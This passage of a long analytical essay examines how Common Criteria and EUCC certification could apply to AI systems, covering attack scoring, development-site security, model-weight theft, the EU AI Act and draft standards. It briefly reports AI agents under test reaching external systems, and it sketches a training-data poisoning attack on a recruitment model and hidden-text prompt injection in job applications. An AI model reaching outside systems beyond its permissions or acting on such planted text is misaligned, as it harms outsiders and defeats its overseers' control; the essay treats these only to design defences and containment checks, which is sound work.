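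AI tools would also undermine part of the filter in BSI's proposal. At the lowest level of risk, evaluators would skip attacks that require training a model, because the assumed attacker couldn't train one. An attacker with an AI assistant that writes and runs the training code may be able to, so this exclusion is worth reconsidering each time the tools improve.

A certification body could lower the thresholds so that existing products continue to pass. "Moderate" would then include attacks that used to count as basic, and buyers could not tell from the label. Keeping the thresholds and re-rating products is more honest, though it costs manufacturers more and some would lose their certificates.

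Laboratories could at least measure instead of guessing. ISO/IEC accepts that, for some attacks, evaluators can establish the rating only by carrying out the whole attack and recording the resources used. They could do this with a widely available AI tool, noting how long the attack took and how much human help it needed. The result would apply only to the tools available that month, whereas the smart-card certificate mentioned earlier is valid until 2031. The same tools might also improve the search for weaknesses. Patel points out that the methodology cannot include a step for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

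### What should a classifier promise?

An attack counts as successful only if it violates one of the product's functional requirements. The catalogue has requirements for identifying users, and the office door's lock violates them if it opens for a stranger. But the automated checkout uses a classifier, a model that assigns each image to a category, and the catalogue has no requirement that it tell an expensive bottle from a cheap one. Unless the company writes that requirement itself, even an attack worth 1 point doesn't change the verdict.

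The usefulness of 25959 therefore depends partly on 26160, where the functional requirements would appear. But 25959, the scoring project, began more than four months earlier and is further along. WG 3 could finish a good method of measuring how hard it is to make a system violate its requirements before anyone has agreed what those requirements should be.

Patel's doubt about what a requirement for a learned component should specify applies even to this simple checkout. If the company promises that the checkout will identify every item correctly, the checkout will probably fail the first time a label is wet or half hidden, even without an attacker. An error limit like those for fingerprints would allow for such mistakes, but it would not cover misleading stickers.

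The company could instead promise that small changes to an image will never change the answer, and define "small" exactly, for example as a maximum change in the brightness of each pixel. That promise would not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. Extending it to such changes would make the checkout worse at distinguishing wines from the same producer, because their labels may differ only in an area the size of a sticker.

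Requiring resistance to attackers with moderate potential instead would be circular, because attack potential points measure the effort needed to violate a requirement. The requirement therefore has to define a violation without referring to the points.

The easiest promise to check is about the system around the classifier. The checkout could weigh each item, compare the result with the expected weight of the recognised product, and call an employee if they differ. An evaluator can test this as easily as the mediator's limit on refunds. The weight check stops a customer from passing off a full bottle as a packet of crisps, but not as a cheaper bottle of the same weight.

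A class of AI requirements would probably have more blanks for the developer to fill in than most entries in the catalogue. The developer would have to specify the conditions under which the claim applies, the changes an attacker may make and the mistakes that count as violations. The shop would then have to read those details closely, because a narrow list of permitted changes could make a weak classifier look robust.

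### The boundary of a hosted model

A target of evaluation is usually understood to be an IT product on the customer's premises, but many AI models run only on their developer's servers. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF, Nürnberg, March 2026* (2026), the group is studying products that may not fit this description, including cloud services, processor designs supplied without a physical chip, and AI. It may recommend a new definition of the target or a broader definition of an IT product, and the results could affect the next revision of Common Criteria.

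It is unclear what evaluators of a hosted model should hold fixed. They could evaluate one set of weights, but the provider might change the instructions or filters around the model the next day, and customers would have no installed version to compare with the certificate. If the target of evaluation included the whole service, the evaluators would also have to examine the provider's servers and the controls over who may change them. If the target excluded these, the evaluators would have to assume they were secure, and customers couldn't ensure that as they could with their own server room.

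## Security of the place where a model is developed

Evaluators would have some experience to draw on if they had to examine an AI provider's servers and the controls over who may change them. From EAL3 upwards, a Common Criteria evaluation covers the developer's premises as well as the product. Evaluators normally visit the premises, and European certification bodies have shared results from visits to chip makers for more than a decade.

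### What evaluators check during development

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells copies that customers install on their own computers. Under the life-cycle requirements, evaluators would look at how the company keeps its records, protects its premises, delivers the model, chooses its tools and repairs flaws. ISO/IEC's reason for this work is that poorly controlled development can introduce vulnerabilities into a product.

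From EAL3 upward, the company needs a written configuration management plan that states who may change each item, how changes are approved and what happens when two people edit the same item at once. For our company, the items would include the training code, the data and the weights. Evaluators check the records for a sample of creations, modifications, deletions and reversions against the plan. They may also interview staff or try to bypass the access controls.

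ISO/IEC tells evaluators to concentrate on whether the system works as planned, not on finding every minor error. This is sensible for 10,000 modules of source code, but checking a sample gives little protection against poisoned training data. If evaluators read 10,000 documents from a collection of 260 million that contains 250 poisoned ones, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

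Development security covers the premises and the people. The company has to state which information is confidential, who may see it, and which material nobody may change without permission. It then describes its locks, its procedures for visitors and departing staff, its checks on new employees, and how it protects its computers. Evaluators check that staff follow the rules. Evaluators who want to skip the site visit should consult the certification body first.

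Under the stricter form of this requirement, the developer must argue that its site's security measures would withstand an attacker with the attack potential claimed for the product. In ISO/IEC's example of a convincing argument, the developer keeps the source code on an isolated computer, installs only the software needed to maintain it and adds nothing afterwards. Someone independent then tries to get into the machine, install a program on it and extract information. A training cluster with thousands of processors and code that researchers change every day differs greatly from this isolated computer.

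Delivery begins when the finished product leaves for the customer. Moving an unfinished product between two of the developer's sites is covered by development security. The instructions must explain how a customer can check that every part has arrived in the right version and, where possible, how to detect an altered or counterfeit copy. Our company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights for customers to compare with that of their own copy.

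The requirement for well-defined tools also applies to the developer's suppliers. It is meant to prevent accidental flaws in a product, such as those that arise when a programming language does not fully define what an instruction means. The software that trains a model can meet this standard, but the training examples cannot, because no manual specifies what behaviour a given example will produce.

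A company that adds flaw repair to its assurance level must track every reported flaw from first suspicion to resolution, describe it well enough for someone to reproduce it, decide on a correction and inform users. It must not ignore a report just because it came from outside. ISO/IEC accepts a notice that stays on a website for a month if users know about it, but not one that appears unannounced for an hour. The next level also requires a way for users to report flaws and some assurance that repairs create no new ones. That assurance is difficult for our company to provide because further training has side effects.

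### A visit to a chip maker

The evaluation methodology describes what to examine at a site but sets no minimum requirements, so two laboratories could disagree about how thick a door should be. European certification bodies, with help from manufacturers and laboratories, set minimums for smart cards and similar devices. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) contains these rules, which concern products that must withstand attackers with high attack potential. The EU's scheme has its own version. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), a page that the EU's cybersecurity agency keeps up to date, lists version 2 of December 2025 as the applicable text.

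Under the 2023 rules, a chip maker starts by listing the forms a chip takes before it becomes a card: layout files, the masks that carry the circuit pattern, silicon wafers, and packaged chips. Each form needs an owner responsible for protecting it. Rejects and scrap need one too, because an attacker can also study a faulty chip.

The company then classifies each asset as public, restricted, sensitive or critical, matching the levels for knowledge of the product in the attack potential table. The Joint Interpretation Library adds a "very critical" class for chip designs so large, and so dependent on special tools, that even an insider would struggle to take a useful copy unnoticed. Staff should have access to anything above restricted only if they need it for their work, and two authorised people should be present throughout any access to critical material.

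Auditors also look at how the company selects and supervises its staff. The company should check applicants' backgrounds as far as local law allows, and every contract needs a confidentiality clause that continues after the job ends. Staff should receive security training every year. When somebody leaves, the company must withdraw their access promptly, or immediately if it dismissed them for misconduct.

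The building needs two layers of protection, one that detects intruders and one that stops them. The company should show that the second layer resists for longer than help takes to arrive. If guards take ten minutes, a door that an intruder can open in eight is inadequate. Auditors also inspect air-conditioning shafts and cable ducts. One example of how to destroy chips is to mill each edge of every chip three times while a camera records the work.

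A chip maker may replace a listed measure with another if it can show that the replacement still achieves the objective. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for passing.

### One audit, several products

Under Common Criteria, a site can be certified independently of any product, and later product evaluations can rely on that certificate. The guidance on site certification responded to developers who wanted to avoid wasting effort on repeated audits of the same site, such as a factory that makes dozens of certified chips.

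Evaluators pass on the details in a site technical audit report. ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025) describes the report as a way to reuse results across similar products, including those from other developers, and across laboratories and certification bodies. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Site Technical Audit Report template* has headings for failures to conform and for checks the next evaluator must make. The template is marked commercially confidential, so a buyer of the chip will not normally see the findings.

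Such reuse has rested largely on practical agreements. The Dutch certification body TrustCB reports in *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* that the main Dutch, French, German and Spanish bodies accepted one another's audit reports for more than a decade, although site certification was never formally part of their scheme. TrustCB expects the agreement to continue under EUCC. It was launching its own site certification service at the time, so it had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but it had also been in talks with the other bodies.

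Outside this group, acceptance is less certain. According to *Site certification*, from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the international recognition arrangements do not automatically cover site certificates, though they support reuse of the results. TrustCB has a written policy on requests to reuse another certification body's results, *Results reuse from 3rd party Certification Bodies*, under which it considers the audit method and the issuing body's accreditation and competence in the field.

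An audit result also ages as staff leave and buildings change. Developers therefore have to repeat audits, at what TrustCB calls "a manageable interval".

This arrangement could suit AI developers better than product certificates do, because a company may replace its model several times while training in the same data centre under the same rules. TrustCB's *Site certification* lists data centres and software development sites among the places TrustCB can certify, provided they contribute to chips, operating systems or applications intended for a Common Criteria or EUCC evaluation. An AI developer could have its training site audited once and use the report for successive models. The report would cover custody of the weights and records, but not the models' behaviour. The company would need a new audit if it moved training to another provider's data centre.

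### Five levels of protection for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposes five security levels for sites where AI is developed. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
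|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

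Nevo and colleagues did not think any developer could reach level 5 at the time, and expected that doing so would take years and government help. Their proposals for the upper levels included completely isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

RAND's attacker levels soon exceed "high" on the Common Criteria scale. A team that spends four months on an attack and needs experts in several fields scores 21 points, 13 for time and 8 for expertise. If it also needs custom-made equipment, the total is 28, which is beyond "high". A criminal syndicate at RAND's third level could mount such an attack. RAND's two highest levels would both fall in this open-ended band, although their budgets differ a hundredfold. A chip maker's audit against "high" attackers is demanding, but a frontier AI developer could not use it to find out whether a determined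 state could steal its model.

Chip makers and AI developers also protect their sites for different reasons. Chip makers keep designs secret mainly because an attacker who knows a card's design can break the card more easily. AI developers protect a model's weights because a thief who takes them has the finished product and can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

In May 2025 Anthropic published its own list of measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. The measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so Anthropic did not claim to meet RAND's fourth level. Several of them closely resemble measures in the life-cycle requirements.

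*Author's comparison of Anthropic's measures of May 2025 with Common Criteria practice*

| Anthropic's measure | Closest life-cycle requirement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two people authorise access to the weights | Two-person rule for critical material | Chip makers should have both people present throughout, whereas an approval may precede hours of unattended work |
| Stricter management of changes | Configuration management | An evaluator would compare a sample of the records with the plan |
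| Staff computers run only approved programs | Isolated computer with only the necessary software | The computers stay connected, and the list of programs can grow |
| A limit on the rate at which data leaves | Attempts to extract information from the isolated computer | The limit slows a theft, and an alarm or a guard has to stop it |

Limiting the rate at which data can leave the network helps protect model weights because the files are large. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes. At a megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than eleven days. The copying has to take longer than the company needs to detect the theft and stop it.

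### The model as a threat to other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents under test at several companies reached external systems. OpenAI and Anthropic announced further safeguards in August and September, so the list above describes Anthropic's controls in 2025, not its current ones.

A limit on outgoing data does little to stop an agent from sending a harmful command, because the command can fit in a few hundred bytes. A link slow enough to delay the theft of a terabyte will still carry those bytes at once. Requiring two managers to approve any copy of the weights would not reveal the command either, because the weights never leave the site.

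The life-cycle requirements also omit harm that the product itself might do to outsiders. ISO/IEC names two dangers at a development site: interference, which somebody could use to plant a vulnerability in the product, and disclosure, which could help somebody exploit one. In both cases, an outsider or a member of staff threatens the product. In the site rules for chip makers, two layers of protection separate authorised from unauthorised people, and auditors interpret every requirement in terms of the product's confidentiality or integrity. If a model under development broke into a stranger's server while its weights remained secret and unaltered, an auditor who applied these rules as written might find no violation.

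At the strictest sites, isolation that protects confidential information also contains the model. A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot reach anyone, and an independent tester who tries to extract information might find the same gap that an agent would use. But a developer may protect confidentiality by other means, such as limiting outgoing data, and then the audit gives no reason to believe that the model is contained. Developers also want to train agents on tasks that involve websites and other services, and complete isolation rules out using real ones.

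Closing the gap would mean reading each requirement a second time with the model in the role of the attacker.

*Author's proposal: the life-cycle requirements with the model as a possible attacker*

| Requirement | Present concern | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Staff change code or data without permission | A named person approves any change that the model makes to training code, tests or logs |
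| Development security | Intruders reach the product | Testers start inside the model's environment, with the model's permissions, and try to reach anything outside it |
| Delivery | Somebody alters the product on its way to the customer | The company treats the first internal use of a new version as a delivery, with checks before it receives tools or network access |
| Tools | A compiler or coding practice introduces flaws | Evaluators examine the test environments and scoring programs, since a mistake there can expose outsiders |
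| Flaw repair | Users do not hear about a vulnerability | The company also tracks harmful behaviour during training and informs the owners of any system affected |

The check on development security would probably be the most useful, and laboratories already know how to do most of it. They would need to repeat it when the model becomes more capable, because an environment that contained last year's version may be inadequate for this year's. A chip maker's site needs another check only when attackers improve, which usually happens more slowly.

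The new delivery check would change more in practice. Scrutiny is now strictest when the product goes to customers, but an agent can do harm on the first day somebody tests it. Before starting a training run or test, a company would therefore need a safety case, which is an argument that the run or test is safe. It might also need an outside auditor to examine that argument.

The flaw remediation requirements in ISO/IEC 15408 oblige the developer to inform the product's users. A model in training may not have users yet, and the owner of an affected server has no contract with the company. Without an explicit duty to inform such people, a developer could follow its certified procedure in full without telling anyone outside the company.

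### Language models inside certified design sites

Chip makers face the converse problem, because the isolation that protects their designs also keeps AI tools out. Dan O'Loughlin of the chip company Qualcomm describes this in *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026), the abstract of an ICCC talk scheduled for 30 September. He writes that version 2 of the site requirements effectively prohibits external networks, cloud platforms and advanced AI tools for the most critical assets, and he sees a growing gap between secure design environments and modern engineering. Qualcomm would benefit from looser rules, but the conflict is real. An attacker can buy a finished chip and study it with any AI service, while the engineers who have to find its weaknesses first are not allowed to share the design with such a service.

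O'Loughlin writes that a change to the rules would have to keep critical data confidential and unaltered, set conditions that evaluators can verify before they trust a cloud environment, and control transfers in both directions between the isolated network and the outside.

Sending a design to a cloud service could lower the chip's rating. In ISO/IEC's general table, an attack that needs critical information scores 11 points for knowledge. If the cloud company's staff can read the same documents under a non-disclosure agreement, an evaluator might class the information as restricted, which scores 3. Other things being equal, an attack worth 25 points would then score 17, and the chip maker could no longer claim that the chip withstands attackers with high potential. The maker would have to show that the provider's staff cannot read the data.

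Running a language model inside the isolated network avoids that disclosure. The conference programme included a talk on using local models in certification work, so some practitioners are considering this. But the site then has to import the model. The 2023 rules call for inspecting anything from an untrusted source that could compromise the product, and nobody can inspect billions of parameters for a backdoor. I would let such a model search for flaws, where a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time, before letting it write any part of the chip's design. Even then, engineers should not treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence that a design is sound.

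Laboratories have a related difficulty with their own AI tools. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) notes that evaluations must be highly reproducible. A second laboratory can repeat an attack that a tool found without repeating the search. But if the tool found nothing, the second laboratory has only the record of a search that might have a different result if repeated.

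## Certification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. The provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, has to show that the system meets these requirements. A cybersecurity certificate can replace part of that proof, so a Common Criteria certificate may serve as legal evidence.

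### What a certificate can prove

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Robustness means resistance to errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resistance to outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI similarly treats wrong answers that occur without an attacker as a safety issue and deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity issue.

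A provider can use a certificate to show compliance only with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under Article 42(2), the provider needs a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act, such as EUCC, and the EU must have published the scheme's reference in its Official Journal (current text on the EU's information site, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 42*). Authorities then presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate or statement covers. Under Recital 122, the duties on accuracy and robustness still apply, and certification remains voluntary (reprinted by the data protection firm DATUREX).

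EUCC may not yet meet the second condition. As of early October 2026, the Official Journal does not seem to have published a reference to EUCC for the AI Act, though providers can check the Journal to confirm this. The Journal published EUCC's rules in February 2024, and a provider could argue that this meets the condition. For technical standards, however, the Commission cites each standard separately under the law it supports. A cautious provider would wait for a similar notice for EUCC or ask the authority.

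In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added another route in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If the product and the manufacturer's processes meet that law's essential requirements, the system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

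An independent laboratory always evaluates a product before it receives an EUCC certificate. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity itself, and an outside body must check the product first only for some product types.

### How EUCC works

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules of EUCC. An accredited certification body issues the certificate after a laboratory has evaluated the product. Companies may not assess their own products under EUCC, so they cannot use it to issue a statement of conformity, the other document that Article 42(2) accepts.

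The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on the depth of the vulnerability analysis, which Common Criteria grades from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker to withstand | Assurance levels that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 | Publicly known weaknesses only | EAL1 |
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | EAL2 and EAL3 |
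| High | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
| High | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | EAL5 |
| High | AVA_VAN.5 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |

A buyer can easily misread "high", because a product may be certified at that level after being tested only against attackers two steps below "high" on the attack potential scale. The office lock that a man wearing printed glasses opened, an attack rated at 18 points, could still pass at this level with AVA_VAN.3. The label on a certified product must also show the AVA_VAN level, so a buyer who knows the scale can tell what strength of attacker the product was tested against.

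For certificates at assurance level "high", a national authority must first authorise both the certification body and the laboratory. It interviews their staff and reviews at least one pilot case. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 are normally open only to products in a listed technical domain or under a listed protection profile. The maker of an AI product outside these categories would need an exception, and the national authority would have to approve the evaluation method before anyone could issue a certificate.

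A certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. During that time, the holder has to watch for reports of vulnerabilities in the product and in the components it depends on. The national authority checks at least 4 per cent of certificates each year, selecting them by risk.

When a product no longer conforms, the certificate holder has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. The holder must then tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified. If another EU law presumes conformity on the basis of the certificate, the national authority also informs the regulator responsible for that law. This would include the AI Act once its presumption applied. A separate procedure covers newly discovered vulnerabilities.

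Updates complicate the certification of AI systems. The certificate holder promises that every product it sells as certified is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. After a change, the holder can ask the certification body to review the certificate, and the body can order a new evaluation if needed. A provider that retrains a model every few months might therefore leave it outside the target of evaluation, but the certificate would then not cover the model for the purposes of Article 42(2).

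Under EUCC, such a certificate or its report must state whether it covers the whole product or only parts, and the holder may promote the product as certified only within that scope. An announcement like Clavister's, which let buyers think a laboratory had examined the firewall's AI functions, would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

### A recruitment system with a partial certificate

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applications, and employers install it on their own servers. Every three months, the company retrains the model on past applications and the recruiters' decisions about them. The system has an EUCC certificate at the "substantial" assurance level with AVA_VAN.2. In the security target, the company claims that only authorised recruiters can read or change applications and that the system logs every access, but it makes no claim about the training data. Suppose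 also that the Official Journal has published EUCC's reference.

*Author's illustration: the effect of the certificate for an invented recruitment system*

| Question | Effect of the certificate | What the company must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider read or change stored applications? | Authorities presume compliance as far as the claims go | That employers receive the certified version |
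| Does the log record attempts to do so? | Authorities presume compliance as far as the claims go | That the log also meets the Act's separate duty on record-keeping |
| Can somebody plant records in the training data? | None | Countermeasures and test results |
| Can hidden text in an application raise its rank? | None | Tests with manipulated applications |
| Is the ranking accurate, and does it cope with faulty input? | None | Measurements of accuracy and robustness |
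| Do the training data suit the employers' applicants? | None | That the data reflect the setting in which employers use the system |

Article 42(1) contains a separate presumption for the last row. If the company trained and tested the system on data from the kind of setting where employers will use it, authorities presume that it meets the Act's corresponding data requirement, Article 10(4). Data that reflects the setting well can still contain planted records.

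Suppose a fraudster wants to sell job seekers a phrase that moves any application to the top. Over three months he submits 300 invented applications with excellent qualifications, each mentioning the same fictitious diploma. Recruiters invite most of these candidates, who never turn up. At the next retraining, the model learns that the diploma predicts an invitation. Every claim in the security target is still true, because the fraudster has not broken into anything.

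Whether 300 applications would be enough depends on the model. The experiments in which 250 documents were enough used language models, so the company has to test its own system. It could plant 300 applications in a copy of the training data, retrain the model, and use the old and new versions to rank the same thousand real applications with and without the diploma. If the diploma moves applications up only in the new version, the attack works.

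The company also needs countermeasures. It could train only on applicants who came to an interview, and search the data for rare phrases that predict invitations unusually well. If it finds one, it can return to the previous model while it deletes the planted records and retrains. It could also limit the damage by sending every applicant with the required qualifications to a recruiter, whatever their rank. Employers who bought the system to save reading time may object to this.

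The Cyber Resilience Act would not remove this work. If the company's declaration under that law covers only access control and logging, it does not cover the planted applications, just as under EUCC. The company might not be able to use this route at all if it offered the system purely as an online service, since the law applies to products.

Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess conformity with the Act. The provider of a recruitment system makes the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to see the poisoning test before the system goes on sale. The company alone has therefore judged the system's defence against poisoning, which is a less mature technology than the access control that an independent laboratory has examined.

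### A draft standard for attacks on AI

The company could judge its defence more easily if it had a standard to follow. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, *prEN 18282* (2026), to support Article 15(5), the paragraph on cybersecurity. If the Official Journal cites the finished standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

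The draft deals exclusively with security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. It is therefore close to a mirror image of the recruitment company's certificate. The provider describes the system's surroundings and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The measures address five groups of problems:

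- data poisoning, including the poisoning of documents that a system retrieves while in use
- model poisoning, in which somebody manipulates the model itself or a pretrained component
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, such as reconstructing training data from the model's answers
- flaws in the model's design or configuration

For each group, the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" means limiting the consequences, as when the recruitment company sends qualified applicants to a recruiter regardless of rank. The chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It also covers acceptance criteria and what testers should assume the attacker knows.

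CEN-CENELEC concede that nobody can eliminate all risks and that some techniques are immature. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but two providers could follow the same standard and end up with very different levels of protection. When a provider assesses itself, no independent party reviews the justification unless an authority asks for it.

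The draft went out for public comment in May 2026, and DIN accepted comments in Germany until 15 July. A formal vote will follow, and the catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The standard would then still have to be cited in the Official Journal. Until that happens, a provider can use the draft for ideas but gains no presumption of conformity by following it.

### The new dates

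The delay in preparing standards is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Union set two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Recruitment, biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

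If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, the recruitment company will have less than eleven months to apply it. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 15 in Section 2. Article 42 is in Section 5, so the presumption that helps to show compliance with Article 15 appears to apply already, more than a year before Article 15 itself does.

A company that lawfully sells at least one copy of an AI system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

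The Act and EUCC treat retraining differently. Under EUCC, any change to the certified part means the product is no longer strictly identical, but an older system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. The company could argue that its quarterly retraining doesn't change the design. An authority might disagree if the new model ranked people very differently. The regulation's explanation of the grace period doesn't mention retraining.

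### Attacking the model or the system around it

Two French projects aim to add AI-specific security to Common Criteria, so that a certificate could cover more of Article 15. Both were on the programme of the Rome conference on 1 October 2026.

Ilyes Azouani of the testing company CLR Labs was to present a protection profile for systems based on machine learning. The abstract, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), describes the profile as modular and independent of the type of AI. CLR Labs proposes vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing of the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines, whereas evaluators of AI security usually try to exploit the model.

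For the recruitment system, a laboratory would try to reach the training data, replace the model's weights or read its configuration. It could also prepare a model file with hidden code that runs when the system loads it, and test whether the system accepts the file. Laboratories have long experience with such attacks. The result is usually clear, because the tester either changed the weights or did not, and a second laboratory can repeat the attempt. Much of the evidence remains valid after retraining, provided the company does not change the software that protects the assets.

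The approach is weak against attacks that don't need to touch a protected asset. The fraudster with the fictitious diploma used the same form as every other applicant, as would someone who hides white text on a white background telling the system to rank him first. Both attacks would work even if a laboratory found the training store and the weights perfectly guarded. The draft standard has separate sections on poisoning resistance and adversarial testing, so a certificate based only on penetration testing would probably leave part of Article 15(5) uncovered. CLR Labs could add modules for these attacks.

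Testing the model directly would expose both problems, but the results would be hard to convert into a pass or fail. Persistent attackers have broken most published defences of language models, so failing a product for one successful manipulation might leave no products to certify. A rule that tolerates some successful attacks needs a limit, and it must define which attacks are so difficult that they should not count, a question that the draft standard ISO/IEC 25959 addresses. The company would also have to repeat the tests after each quarterly retraining.

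The scope of the evaluation should depend on who can supply the system's input. If only trusted staff can feed data to a model, protecting its assets removes most of an attacker's opportunities. A recruitment system takes input from any job applicant, so its evaluation should also cover attacks on the model. The laboratory could give a pass or fail for asset protection and report the results of attacks on the model as measurements, with the number of attempts and the attackers' assumed knowledge. An employer could use those figures even if no one had agreed on an acceptable limit.

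The other project comes from ANSSI, which started a working group in 2025 with French laboratories and other organisations. According to the abstract of *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (ICCC, 2026), the group has produced methods based on Common Criteria, "with some extensions", that are not tied to a particular use or evaluation level. The extensions suggest that the group found the existing requirements insufficient. ANSSI does not appear to have published the methods, so it is unclear how far they involve attacks on the model.

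The two projects also need different approvals. Before a developer can claim that a product conforms to the CLR Labs profile under EUCC, a public certification body, or a private one with the national authority's consent, has to certify the profile. ANSSI is seeking international approval for its methods, which will probably take longer but would allow laboratories in several countries to test AI products in the same way.

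## What happened to products that were certified

Companies have obtained Common Criteria certificates for more than 25 years, and some certified products turned out to have serious flaws. These failures alone do not show whether certification makes products safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones and account for how thoroughly people had looked for flaws in each.

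### 5,356 certificates and a list of known flaws

The broadest study so far, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), compares certified products only with one another. It collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, then automatically compared each product's name, maker and version with the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a public list of disclosed flaws. In a hand-checked sample of 100 certificates, 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

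The programs linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certificates, about 7 per cent of all certificates. This share is probably too low, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database and the rest count as having no vulnerabilities. More than half of the 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for products in general, because a product is more likely to be in the database once somebody has reported a flaw in it.

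About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The certified version may already have fixed the other 41 per cent, so evaluators did not necessarily miss them. The most common mistakes, such as buffer overflows and missing input checks, were much the same as in open-source software.

Janovsky and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (stricter requirements always go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities) through 0 (no relation) to 1. They do not give the share of vulnerable products at each assurance level.

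| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Flaw repair | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products certified at higher assurance levels had about as many recorded vulnerabilities as the others, but theirs were less severe on average. The rank correlation between assurance level and severity was modest (−0.28), so assurance level accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the severity ranks.

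Companies choose their own evaluation level, and one that pays for a higher level may also employ better engineers, so thorough evaluation may not be the cause. The average severity column covers only products with at least one vulnerability. It also leaves out smart cards, which hold many of the higher-level certificates, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

The last row shows how reporting can distort such figures. Products whose makers had committed to stricter flaw repair had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested only for negative correlations, but this positive correlation would pass their own threshold for significance if tested in the other direction. The count is higher because companies that accept reports and publish repairs add more entries to the database, not because repairing flaws makes products worse.

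The study also counts flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation did not cover. The certificate for one network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network interface. The data also omit flaws that evaluators find before certification and the company then repairs. Finding and repairing these flaws may be the main benefit of an evaluation, but outsiders cannot count them.

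Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates for certified products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the company left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. Another update repaired three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public before the certificate was issued. Several companies argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

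### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, now known as ROCA, affecting RSA keys, which people use for encryption and digital signatures. The public part of an RSA key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can find the primes from *N*.

A software library from the chip maker Infineon built each prime *p* from a fixed pattern:

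*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

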